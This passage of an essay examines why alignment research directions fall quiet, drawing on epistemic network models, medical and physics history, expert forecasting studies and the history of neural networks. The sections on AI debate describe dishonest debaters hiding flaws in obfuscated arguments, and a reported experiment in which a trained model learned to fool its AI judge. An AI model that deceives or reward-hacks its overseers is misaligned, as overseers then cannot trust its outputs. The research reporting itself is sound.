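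Kevin Zollman modelled this kind of mistake in 2007 and again in 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the simpler version. Doctors choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old rate but think the new one could be either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random opinion. In each round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients the treatment that seems better, then updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If at any point every doctor prefers the old treatment, nobody collects further data on the new one, and the mistake becomes permanent.

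Zollman compared groups in which every doctor hears from all the others with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor hears from only two others. The ring groups took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better treatment. When all the doctors see the same unlucky results, they can all abandon the new treatment at once. In a ring, unlucky results reach only a few doctors, and the rest continue testing.

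This seems to imply that researchers should sometimes know less about one another's work. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with other numbers and found that the ring has an advantage only when the problem is very hard. The table gives their results for ten doctors and the binomial probability that the new treatment looks worse than the old one in one doctor's 1,000 patients.

| True success rate of the new treatment | Chance that one doctor's results mislead | Advantage of the ring |
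|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | largest |
| 51% | 25% | less than 2 percentage points |
| 52.5% | 5% | none |

The advantage also shrinks as the group grows or as each doctor treats more patients per round. With 100 doctors and a true rate of 50.1%, the fully connected group chose correctly 99.12% of the time and needed 20 rounds on average, while the ring always chose correctly but needed 1,977. Zollman now accepts that the value of continuing to pursue several approaches depends on how hard the problem is.

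A quiet alignment direction may well be in the difficult range, because it has few researchers, their experiments are small, and a promising method can be hard to tell from a useless one. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities these models describe. They also think there are better remedies than keeping researchers ignorant, since scarce data causes the problem. A field can require a set amount of evidence before it abandons an idea, or rely on a few stubborn people to keep testing it, as some did with neural networks.

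### What happened before Palmer's study

Palmer may not have ended the research, because almost no one was left doing it. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before his study. Of the 162 papers they read or searched, 145 contained the string "acid". Four named bacteria as a possible cause, three of them only in passing.

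The bacterial explanation of ulcers had lost support for several reasons. Early in the century one researcher had blamed a common gut bacterium. Another, Edward Rosenow, blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, which he recommended removing surgically. Others could not reproduce either researcher's results, and Rosenow's theory had lost all credit by 1940. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could cause ulcers, and treated patients successfully by cutting the nerve that controls its release. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

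Some researchers found bacteria in stomachs both before and after Palmer's study. They assumed healthy stomachs were sterile and treated the bacteria as accidental or as a result of the ulcer.

By 1950, two of the explanations for low activity applied. People had tried the bacterial idea and failed, but with the wrong bacteria and, in Rosenow's case, in the wrong part of the body. Most of the field then stopped considering the general idea without refuting it. The 162 papers hardly discussed bacteria, so someone who read them all would have found little argument against the idea.

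According to Radomski and colleagues, Šešelja and Straßer argue that the idea was still worth pursuing in the 1950s and that its supporters could have answered each of the main objections. In particular, Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable. Palmer cited their paper. Freedberg and Barron's study was small and inconclusive, but it showed what a better test would look like.

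The textual evidence covers only English-language papers that the database had labelled as being about the causes of ulcers, and software had assigned some of those labels. A wider search of PubMed for the same years, using "peptic ulcer" and words beginning with "bacter", found only ten papers, most of them about something else. The bacterial explanation may have had more support in other languages or in unpublished work, but it was probably not a serious rival in the main English-language journals.

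Radomski and colleagues use this history to question how often Zollman's mechanism operates outside models. When a mistaken result spreads widely, more people can also notice the mistake. They add that researchers usually disagree openly about a promising idea rather than all dropping it together. They found few famous cases of premature rejection, and none clearly caused by the wide circulation of a misleading result. But the historical record is a biased sample. We know about the ulcer case because someone eventually revived the idea, whereas a good idea that a field rejected and never revived would still look like a bad one.

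### A rejection that survived a new test

The field seems to have been right to reject cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Other laboratories could not reproduce the effect, and most scientists soon stopped considering cold fusion a respectable subject.

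The philosopher Huw Price argued in 2015 that cold fusion had fallen into a "reputation trap". Anyone who takes the claims seriously risks ridicule, so competent people don't investigate, and the lack of good new evidence then seems to justify the ridicule. The original failures to reproduce the effect still count against it. But if Price is right, 25 years without a confirmed success are weaker evidence than they would be if more capable people had been looking.

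Google began funding a new investigation of cold fusion the same year, partly because the original judgement might have been premature. The group, which included researchers from several universities, reported in *Nature* in 2019 that it had found no evidence of the effect. Some of the conditions that supporters consider necessary proved difficult to create, so the result doesn't rule out every version of the claim. The project did produce useful work on how metals absorb hydrogen and how to measure small amounts of heat.

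The retest is better evidence than the long silence before it because it came from people with the motive and means to look. Price could still be right about the pressure on reputations, since it took a wealthy company to pay for the test and a young researcher building a career would have had more to lose. A reputation trap can prevent fair tests of bad ideas as easily as good ones, so a bad idea may go unrefuted.

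### When a leading scientist dies

It is hard to measure how far researchers defer to prominent people, because we rarely see what a field would have done without them. In a 2019 paper, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin estimated this by studying the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared what happened in those specialities with what happened in similar ones whose leading scientists lived.

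After the death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the speciality, while people who had never worked with the scientist published more. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The economists found little sign that the leading scientists had blocked outsiders by controlling journals or grants. More often, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge those scientists.

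So some of the newcomers' approaches were probably available earlier and had attracted few people for reasons other than merit. High citation counts show that other researchers found the papers useful, but they don't show that the leader was wrong to favour something else. The effect might also be smaller in alignment, where many people change topics every few years and argue in public with the best-known researchers. But the field is small enough that one person's low opinion of an idea can reach nearly everyone in it.

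### What alignment researchers think of each other's directions

A survey should be able to reveal a tacit consensus, if one exists. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. They rated how promising different research directions were, then predicted how the whole community would rate them.

The researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical work on current models, such as eliminating deception and making a model's goals robust, and then by plans to have AI systems do the alignment research. They were least enthusiastic about theoretical work, including provably safe systems and corrigibility. Their predictions matched this order closely, so the field's low opinion of theory was common knowledge among its members, even if few had argued for it in print.

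Accurate predictions don't show that the opinion is right, because people in a cascade would also agree with each other and know that they did. The ratings also covered broad categories, so a low score for theory is weak evidence about any particular idea within it. The respondents generally did not think that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well, so they could rank the existing options confidently and still believe that good ones were missing.

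Their predictions were worse on other questions. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but thought their colleagues did. Most also rejected the view that alignment research and work on AI capabilities are mutually exclusive, but expected the community to accept it. A newcomer who asked an alignment researcher what the field thinks could therefore learn which directions are popular but be misled about the beliefs behind their popularity.

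A parallel survey of about 250 people in effective altruism suggests where such mistakes come from. Respondents predicted that their community would give AI and other existential risks an average rating of 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. AE Studio points out that the predictions matched the pattern of funding better than the real opinions did. Respondents may have inferred what others believed from where the money went. If alignment researchers do the same, they will assume that their colleagues have considered and rejected a poorly funded direction, even when those colleagues have no view on it.

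The sample limits what the survey can show about expert judgement. AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents through two online forums. Most were under 30, about 60% had worked in the field for less than two years, and 18% led or helped to lead an organisation. Newcomers have less evidence of their own and more reason to copy others, so their agreement may reflect fewer independent judgements than there were answers. AE Studio also had an interest in the result. It says the neglected approaches it pursues would probably fall into the unpopular theory category, and it takes the findings as support for those approaches.

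More recent surveys have covered particular directions in less detail. In February 2026, 59 people who lead or influence work on existential risk said which areas should get more resources. Only 15% put technical AI safety research among the three fields that most needed a significant increase, but the questions did not distinguish between technical directions. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views and had directed them to memos supporting one of the priorities they later endorsed. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. They disagreed about how many independent opinions the 59 answers represented, which is also the main question to ask about any tacit consensus.

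The research group CaML has polled the wider community on disputed questions in alignment, after putting the same questions to a panel of 15 alignment researchers. The organisers say people they talked to have very different intuitions about where the community stands. One respondent called agent foundations neglected compared with everything else. The respondent acknowledged that others might think it too intractable to be useful, but said "it looks like barely anyone is trying". Another complained that the questions were so loosely worded that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on the definitions.

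A survey of a tacit consensus would need to ask about narrower directions. It could also ask whether each person had worked on each direction, read a detailed argument about it or only heard that it was unpromising. The answers might show that 40 negative opinions rest on three attempts and one influential conversation, or on 20 separate attempts.

### How well experts predict results

Even independent judgements are worth little if the people making them can't tell good ideas from bad ones. Researchers have some skill at a related task, predicting which published findings will hold up when someone repeats the study. In 2021 Gordon and colleagues pooled four projects in which researchers traded bets on replications in psychology and economics. The market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of 103 findings. But the traders could read the original paper, including its sample size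 and the strength of its evidence, while a researcher who dismisses an untested idea has no results to examine.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested something closer to that. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into unsafe answers, and removed the results. The task was to predict which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. To compare with human experts, they chose 45 pairs from language model research on five topics, including alignment. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each topic, 68% of whom had published on the topic they judged. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

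The majority vote of the five experts was right for 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as tossing a coin. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so they may have had some skill, but probably not much. Accuracy rose to 60% when Wen and colleagues counted only the best expert on each topic, but they identified the best experts from the same answers, so that figure is no evidence of skill. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average.

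The experts agreed with each other more often than they were right. On average, an expert's prediction matched the majority of the five 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. Wen and colleagues note that 75.1% is close to the rate at which reviewers agree about conference papers. The experts did share at least one bias, as they were often wrong about pairs in which the more mathematically complex method was the worse one.

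The test was hard in several respects. Both methods in each pair had been good enough for someone to describe in a paper, so the experts never had to identify a hopeless idea, which may be easier. The 45 pairs were also harder than the rest of the collection, at least for the AI system that Wen and colleagues built, which got 64.4% of them right but 77% of the full set of 1,585. An expert who has spent a month on a direction also knows more than one who has read two summaries in nine minutes. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of quick judgements between plausible ideas. Many dismissals of quiet research directions are probably judgements of this kind, since few people spend a month on an idea they expect to reject.

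Suppose that experts who consider a new direction briefly are right 60% of the time, which is generous given these results. One expert's dismissal then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability that the idea is unworkable from 50% to 60%. Five independent dismissals raise it to 88%, but if four of the five experts are repeating the first one's opinion, it stays at 60%. So a tacit consensus deserves considerable weight only when several people have reached it separately, rather than repeating one person's first impression.

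AI systems could provide another assessment. Wen and colleagues combined a version of GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas, with a tool that searched for related papers. General-purpose models from early 2025 did no better than chance without that training. On 35 unpublished ideas, whose results could not have been in the training data, the system was right 63.6% of the time. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference to its accuracy, so it seems less influenced by reputation than a person would be. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extended the approach to much smaller models, trained on 11,488 pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards, to shortlist ideas before anyone pays for experiments.

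These systems learn from what researchers chose to try and then publish. They can compare two methods for a task that already has a benchmark, but many quiet alignment directions have no benchmark and few published results. Most of the failures that would teach a system to recognize an unworkable idea also go unpublished. A system's assessment is more independent than that of another researcher who has heard the same talk, but the papers it learned from reflect the field's preferences, including its unspoken ones.

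## Ideas that stall on an obstacle and return when it lifts

A field can be right to drop an idea that needs a method or machine nobody has yet. Once somebody supplies what was missing, that reason no longer holds, but people who left years earlier have little cause to check, so the field can go on ignoring the idea when it shouldn't. Neural networks, which nearly all of today's AI runs on, were in this position for about two decades, and debate between AI systems was in a similar one for a few years.

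### What stopped the perceptron

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort patterns into classes. Each input had a weight. The machine added up the weights of the active inputs, fired if the total exceeded a threshold, and changed the weights after a mistake. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights would sort the patterns correctly, the machine would find one after a finite number of corrections.

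For some tasks, no setting of the weights and threshold works. One is exclusive-or, in which a unit with two inputs should fire only when exactly one of them is on. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold T. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off and the total is 0, so T can't be negative. It must fire when either input is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed T. But then their sum exceeds 2T, which is at least T, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

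An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem by suppressing the output when both inputs are on. People could set the weights of such a two-layer network by hand, but nobody had a reliable way to make the network learn them, because they had no rule for deciding which inner connections to change when the output was wrong.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a 1961 review that already used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single-layer network, and that reported no general method for training the layers between input and output. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University found a procedure that worked in small trials, but it lacked the guarantee that single-layer training had. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". The group turned to antennas, where its single-layer rule worked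 very well, and the rule was later used in cheap modems. A second group, at the Stanford Research Institute, had also failed to train a second layer and was running out of money by the mid-1960s. One of its members, Nils Nilsson, still expected neural networks to be useful one day, but thought the group had gone about as far as it could.

Both groups had moved on by the time Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1969) published *Perceptrons*. The book deals with machines in which fixed detectors, each covering a set of points in an image, feed a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can determine whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector covers every point. They also proved that if each detector covers at most a fixed number of points, the machine can't determine whether a figure in a large image is in one piece.

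In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved limits only for networks with one adjustable layer. They offered an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" for networks with more, and called it an important research problem to explain or reject that judgment. They allowed that somebody might discover "some powerful convergence theorem".

The field took Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks had no future. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach based on explicit rules, which was gaining control of funding and authority. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university lecture notes, lists some of the mistaken inferences. People inferred "neural networks are useless for vision" from "bounded detectors can't recognise connected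 figures", and "no such way exists" from "nobody knows an efficient way to train several layers".

O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the "sterile" passage "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". The passage was badly wrong as a forecast, but Minsky and Papert had labelled it as intuition. Their book came out about three years after Widrow and Nilsson stopped, so it can't explain why they did. More plausibly, it gave other people a respectable reason not to start again.

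### The training rule and the hardware

Back-propagation removed the obstacle. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth response, so a small change to any weight changes the output slightly. It works backwards from an error at the output to calculate how much each inner weight contributed. The method spread among neural network researchers in the 1980s, and the controversy had reopened by the end of the decade.

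Back-propagation has no guarantee like the one for Rosenblatt's machine. It can settle on a poor set of weights, although in practice it usually finds good ones. Widrow's group had wanted a rule as dependable as its single-layer one, so researchers got past the obstacle partly by accepting a less dependable rule.

The missing rule may also have existed before they gave up. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates the invention of back-propagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Yet most AI researchers did not accept deep networks, those with many layers, as promising until about 2012. Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware. Training a deep network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which ordinary processors do slowly because data reaches them from memory through a single narrow channel. Several teams built special machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but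 too few buyers existed to cover the cost.

In the 2000s researchers found that graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games, could do many of these multiplications at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers reported solving the same problem with two cores and four GPUs.

Hooker's term "hardware lottery" describes a research idea that wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Until the mid-1990s, for example, AI researchers favoured programming languages that suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write.

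The argument is hard to test, as Hooker acknowledges, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks, a computer vision design meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. Their low popularity doesn't show whether they are an overlooked good idea or a mediocre one. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once and may be losing out because chip makers optimise for transformers, the standard design.

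### Debate and the obfuscated argument

Some alignment directions, including assistance games, in which an AI system must learn what a person wants, have stalled for lack of better algorithms. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, needed new theory. In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers, and training rewards the one that a human judge picks. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow it to one disputed point.

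*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One debater writes a large change to a program, and the other says a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. They trace the calculation step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library is installed, a fact the judge can look up.

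The theory behind the proposal was encouraging. A judge who can only check a written proof of polynomial length, meaning a length that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, can settle the problems in a class called NP. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that a judge who hears a debate with a polynomial number of rounds can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. But the original proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find a flaw if one existed.

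In 2020 Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others tested debate with people as debaters and judges, using physics questions. They ran into the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that there was a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about an honest argument, which was often long and complicated too, so the judge couldn't tell which complaint to believe.

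Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that x is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. To expose the lie, the honest debater must name the range that does. That requires finding a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do it. If the honest debater guesses, and the dishonest one divides each chosen range into ten again, the chance that the chosen range contains a factor is one in ten after one round and one in a million after six.

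A judge could learn to distrust this trick, but the dishonest physics arguments looked much like honest ones. Unless someone could tell the two apart, debaters with limited computing power could establish only conclusions whose full argument was short enough to write out and check, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. This limit removed most of the advantage the 2018 theory had offered.

Work on debate then slowed, though it never stopped. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) includes a summary of earlier research that cites no debate papers from 2019 to 2021, two from 2022, two from 2023 and three from 2024. The two from 2022 found that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text they hadn't fully read. The summary is selective and leaves out the 2020 experiments. Paper counts also miss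 work in progress. In an undated talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described debate as his group's main agenda for getting reliable answers out of AI systems. Still, a newcomer searching in 2022 would have found a four-year-old proposal with a known flaw and two discouraging experiments.

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague published a protocol in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. It avoids obfuscation by making debaters write out the complete argument. In the programming example, the first debater would have to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance.

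### How prover-estimator debate works

The 2025 protocol brings back the narrowing but changes who has to find the flaw. The first debater, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. In the original version, the second debater, Bob, had to pick the false one. Now he only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question a person can judge. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate was, provided she got the direction right.

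Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can only guess, so she will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 0.01. So she gains almost nothing from an error she can't find herself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win this protocol against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. They also prove that Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable, using not much more computation than she does.

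An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The first example below is from the paper, and the other two follow from the definition.

| Argument | What would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of studies say a drug works, so most do | errors in a quarter of the favourable studies | 4 |
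| 50 of 99 studies say it works, so most do | an error in any one of the 50 | 50 |
| A proof with 50 steps, all of them necessary | an error in any one step | 50 |

With d rounds, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For three rounds, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and about 1/6,000,000 when ρ is 50. So the protocol suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence much better than conclusions that one mistake would ruin. Alice can look for a sturdier argument, but she may not be able to find one for some true claims.

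The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on hers. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide her argument into a few pieces at a time.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong. According to a footnote in the July 2026 revision, the preprint had defined stability incorrectly, and three co-authors found and fixed the error. For about a year, anyone checking whether the obstacle had lifted would have found a proof that didn't hold as stated.

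### Where debate stands in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed several of these restrictions for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. In the drug example, he has a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim if Alice is lying. Over three rounds that becomes one in 64, so the debaters have to repeat the debate a few hundred times to be fairly sure of catching her. If each claim divides into 99, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 subclaims. The guarantees hold for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

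They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. All earlier theoretical work on debate had treated it this way. To extend debate to more problems, theorists now have to assume something about how people judge.

Experiments with debate training have found benefits and a new obstacle. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. But in early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length,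 and the team had to limit it to 150 words or fewer. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

Carro and colleagues tested people and AI systems as judges of two competing statements about science or technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while questioning a single AI adviser did not help. Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

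*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls debate the leading method for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, but objects that most positive findings come from tests that hide reference material from the judge. The two experiments above did not rely on hiding material. Theorists have also turned to new questions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines how little of a transcript a judge needs to read, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that theory should concentrate on learning. Debate is no longer a quiet research direction. The problem found in 2020 has a theoretical solution for stable arguments, and the judge's own mistakes have become a pressing practical problem.

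### How often old papers revive

Neural networks and debate are both famous because they came back, so we can't infer much from them about how often quiet ideas do. The closest we have to a general measurement is of papers that get few citations for years and then many. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) examined 22.4 million papers from more than a century of natural and social science.

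Their "beauty coefficient", B, measures how late and how suddenly recognition arrived. Draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year, c₀, to its citations in its best year, c_m, which came m years after publication. The coefficient adds up how far the actual citations c_t fell below that line each year, and divides each shortfall by that year's citations:

B = Σ [(c_m − c₀) × t/m + c₀ − c_t] / max(1, c_t), for t = 0 to m

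A paper with no citations for 20 years and then 20 in one year has a B of 190. If it had received five a year from the year after publication until that final year of 20, B would be 19. A paper whose citations peak in its first year has a B of 0.

The study doesn't yield a single rate of revival because there is no natural cut-off between ordinary papers and late bloomers. The top 1% of papers have a B of at least about 33, and the top 1,000, roughly one in 22,000, have a B of at least about 318. Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional, while *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls it more or less rare. The disagreement is partly about where to draw the line, and *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that the measure leaves this to the user. By either description, a small minority of papers receive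 late and intense recognition. Van Raan found in earlier work, summarised in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), that the chance of revival falls rapidly the longer a paper goes almost uncited.

Researchers in other fields often revive stalled ideas. For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. A 1977 study of friendships in a small group went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists used its data to test their methods. Someone checking a stalled direction should therefore also search neighbouring fields.

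These figures don't show how often a good idea recovers from an obstacle. They leave out ideas that someone tried and abandoned without publishing, as well as about 12.8 million papers that nobody had cited. Most papers with a low B were cited most in an early year and were never dormant. An idea can also revive without new citations to its original paper, as when researchers reinvent it and cite the new version. And citations in papers capture only one kind of use. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated B separately from citations in papers and in patents, and found almost no correlation between the two (0.09).

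### Stating an obstacle so that someone can check it

To judge whether a particular direction is ready to return, you need more than general rates. You need to know what stopped it, in terms specific enough to look up. "Deep networks are sterile" is too vague, because you can't tell from it what would have to change. A better statement includes the step that fails, the conditions under which it fails, and a result that would prove the statement out of date.

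| Vague objection | Version that someone can check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks can't learn | No known rule trains two adjustable layers to compute exclusive-or | False since back-propagation |
| Debate fails on complex questions | A debater can win with a false argument whose flaw an equally able opponent can't find | Solved in theory for stable arguments, open for others |
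| Debate theory has reached its limit | No protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better | Proved, so progress needs a different assumption |
| AI critics mislead the judge | A critic with no word limit wins almost every debate, whatever the quality of the solution | Seen in early runs by Kenton and colleagues, who have only a partial remedy |

What to check depends on what supports the claim that there is an obstacle. A theorem remains true, but a new method may fall outside its assumptions. The 1960s proof that a single-layer perceptron can't compute exclusive-or is still valid, but it doesn't apply to a network with an extra layer. If the support is a series of failed attempts, one success anywhere would overturn the claim. If the support is only someone's intuition, there may be no obstacle, and the first step is to work out what we would observe if the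 intuition were right.

The condition should be no stricter than the task requires. "No rule is guaranteed to train two layers" would have remained true long after back-propagation was working, and it is still true today. Writing down what result would remove the obstacle before searching for it also helps, because an enthusiast can always find a recent paper that seems to come close. If that result is a proof, it needs checking. The first version of the prover-estimator theorem, for example, was mistaken.

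An idea may also face more than one obstacle. Researchers had a usable rule for training deep networks by the 1980s but lacked suitable hardware for roughly another 20 years. Someone who retried deep networks in 1990, knowing only that a training rule had been missing, could have concluded from the disappointing results that the idea itself was bad.

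## Signals that separate the explanations

An empty search is weak evidence, so you need other observations that are common under one explanation and rare under another. You will probably have to collect them yourself. Introducing the first annual review of the field, Gavin wrote that alignment has almost no common knowledge of what people have abandoned and why, or of what they have renamed.

The table compares ten observations with the seven explanations for low activity. A plus means the observation makes the explanation more likely, a minus means it makes the explanation less likely, and a zero means it makes little difference. If you look for something and don't find it, each plus becomes a minus and each minus a plus, though the effect may be much weaker or stronger.

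| Observation | Untried | Failed, published | Failed, unpublished | Dismissed untested | Blocked | Renamed | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of an attempt with no reported result | − | − | + | − | + | 0 | + |
| Activity rose, then fell quickly | − | + | 0 | − | + | + | 0 |
| The founders left and gave a technical reason | − | + | + | 0 | + | − | − |
| Insiders, asked separately, give the same specific objection | − | + | + | + | + | − | − |
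| The objection rests on a test or a proof, not on taste | − | + | + | − | + | 0 | 0 |
| A named obstacle still holds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | − | − |
| Incentives or missing tools would keep people away anyway | + | − | − | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| Groups that can test in private have moved away | − | + | + | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| The same method turns up under another name | − | 0 | 0 | − | − | + | 0 |
| Independent evidence suggests that the idea is promising | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | + | + |

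The signs come from reasoning about each case, and nobody has measured them. An unpublished failure and an obstacle share half their signs, because a team that hits an obstacle also often stops without publishing. The best way to tell them apart is to find out what stopped the team.

### Past attempts and the shape of activity

A grant to test an idea, or an abandoned code repository for it, makes it much less likely that nobody has tried the idea, but doesn't show why the attempt ended or whether the team was any good. Discussion, such as the early essays on alignment pretraining, is also easy to mistake for an attempt.

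A rise and fall in the number of papers means people once thought the direction worth joining, while a flat line suggests they never joined. A fall by itself is normal. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021) fits many fields to one curve that runs from creation and adoption through a peak to early and late decay. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) describes topics with limited applications that spread within a few years, after which their share of publications shrank over decades. Topics that became useful to industry or other researchers, such as lasers, grew at least as fast as physics as a whole.

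You would expect most topics without wide applications, even sound ones, to decline slowly. A collapse within two or three years is more informative, because a bad result, a lost funder or a change of name probably caused it. But a direction with three researchers and six papers is too small to show a clear trend, and one person changing jobs can look like a collapse.

A flat line raises the separate question of whether ideas that nobody has written about tend to be good. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models write research proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025, then checked whether any 2026 paper contained a similar idea. Eleven reviewers scored 96 of the proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. Proposals with no similar 2026 paper scored 47 out of 100 for expected success, while those with one scored 54. Zhong and colleagues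 conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

This is mild evidence that a flat line counts against an idea. Nobody ran the experiments, so the scores are reviewers' forecasts, and the two groups of proposals were only about one point apart in overall rating. Language models also generated the ideas, and their unusual proposals may be worse than a researcher's. Human papers that no AI proposal resembled scored slightly higher for expected success than the other human papers (72 against 69), so being unlike other work is not in itself a sign of weakness.

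Work can also disappear from a count because the vocabulary changes. *BackTrend* (2026), a benchmark for predicting which scientific topics will grow, includes multimodal AI (systems that combine text with images or other data). Its collection on the topic grew from 448 papers in 2019 to 1,924 in 2023, but the directions behind the growth in 2024 had no earlier history there. The topic's vocabulary had only recently settled. A search of the collection would have missed any earlier work that existed elsewhere under other names.

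The opposite mistake is to define a direction so broadly that it includes work that only sounds similar. If a result that discredited that work would not count against your idea, the two are different directions, and your idea may still be untried.

### Departures, incentives and private tests

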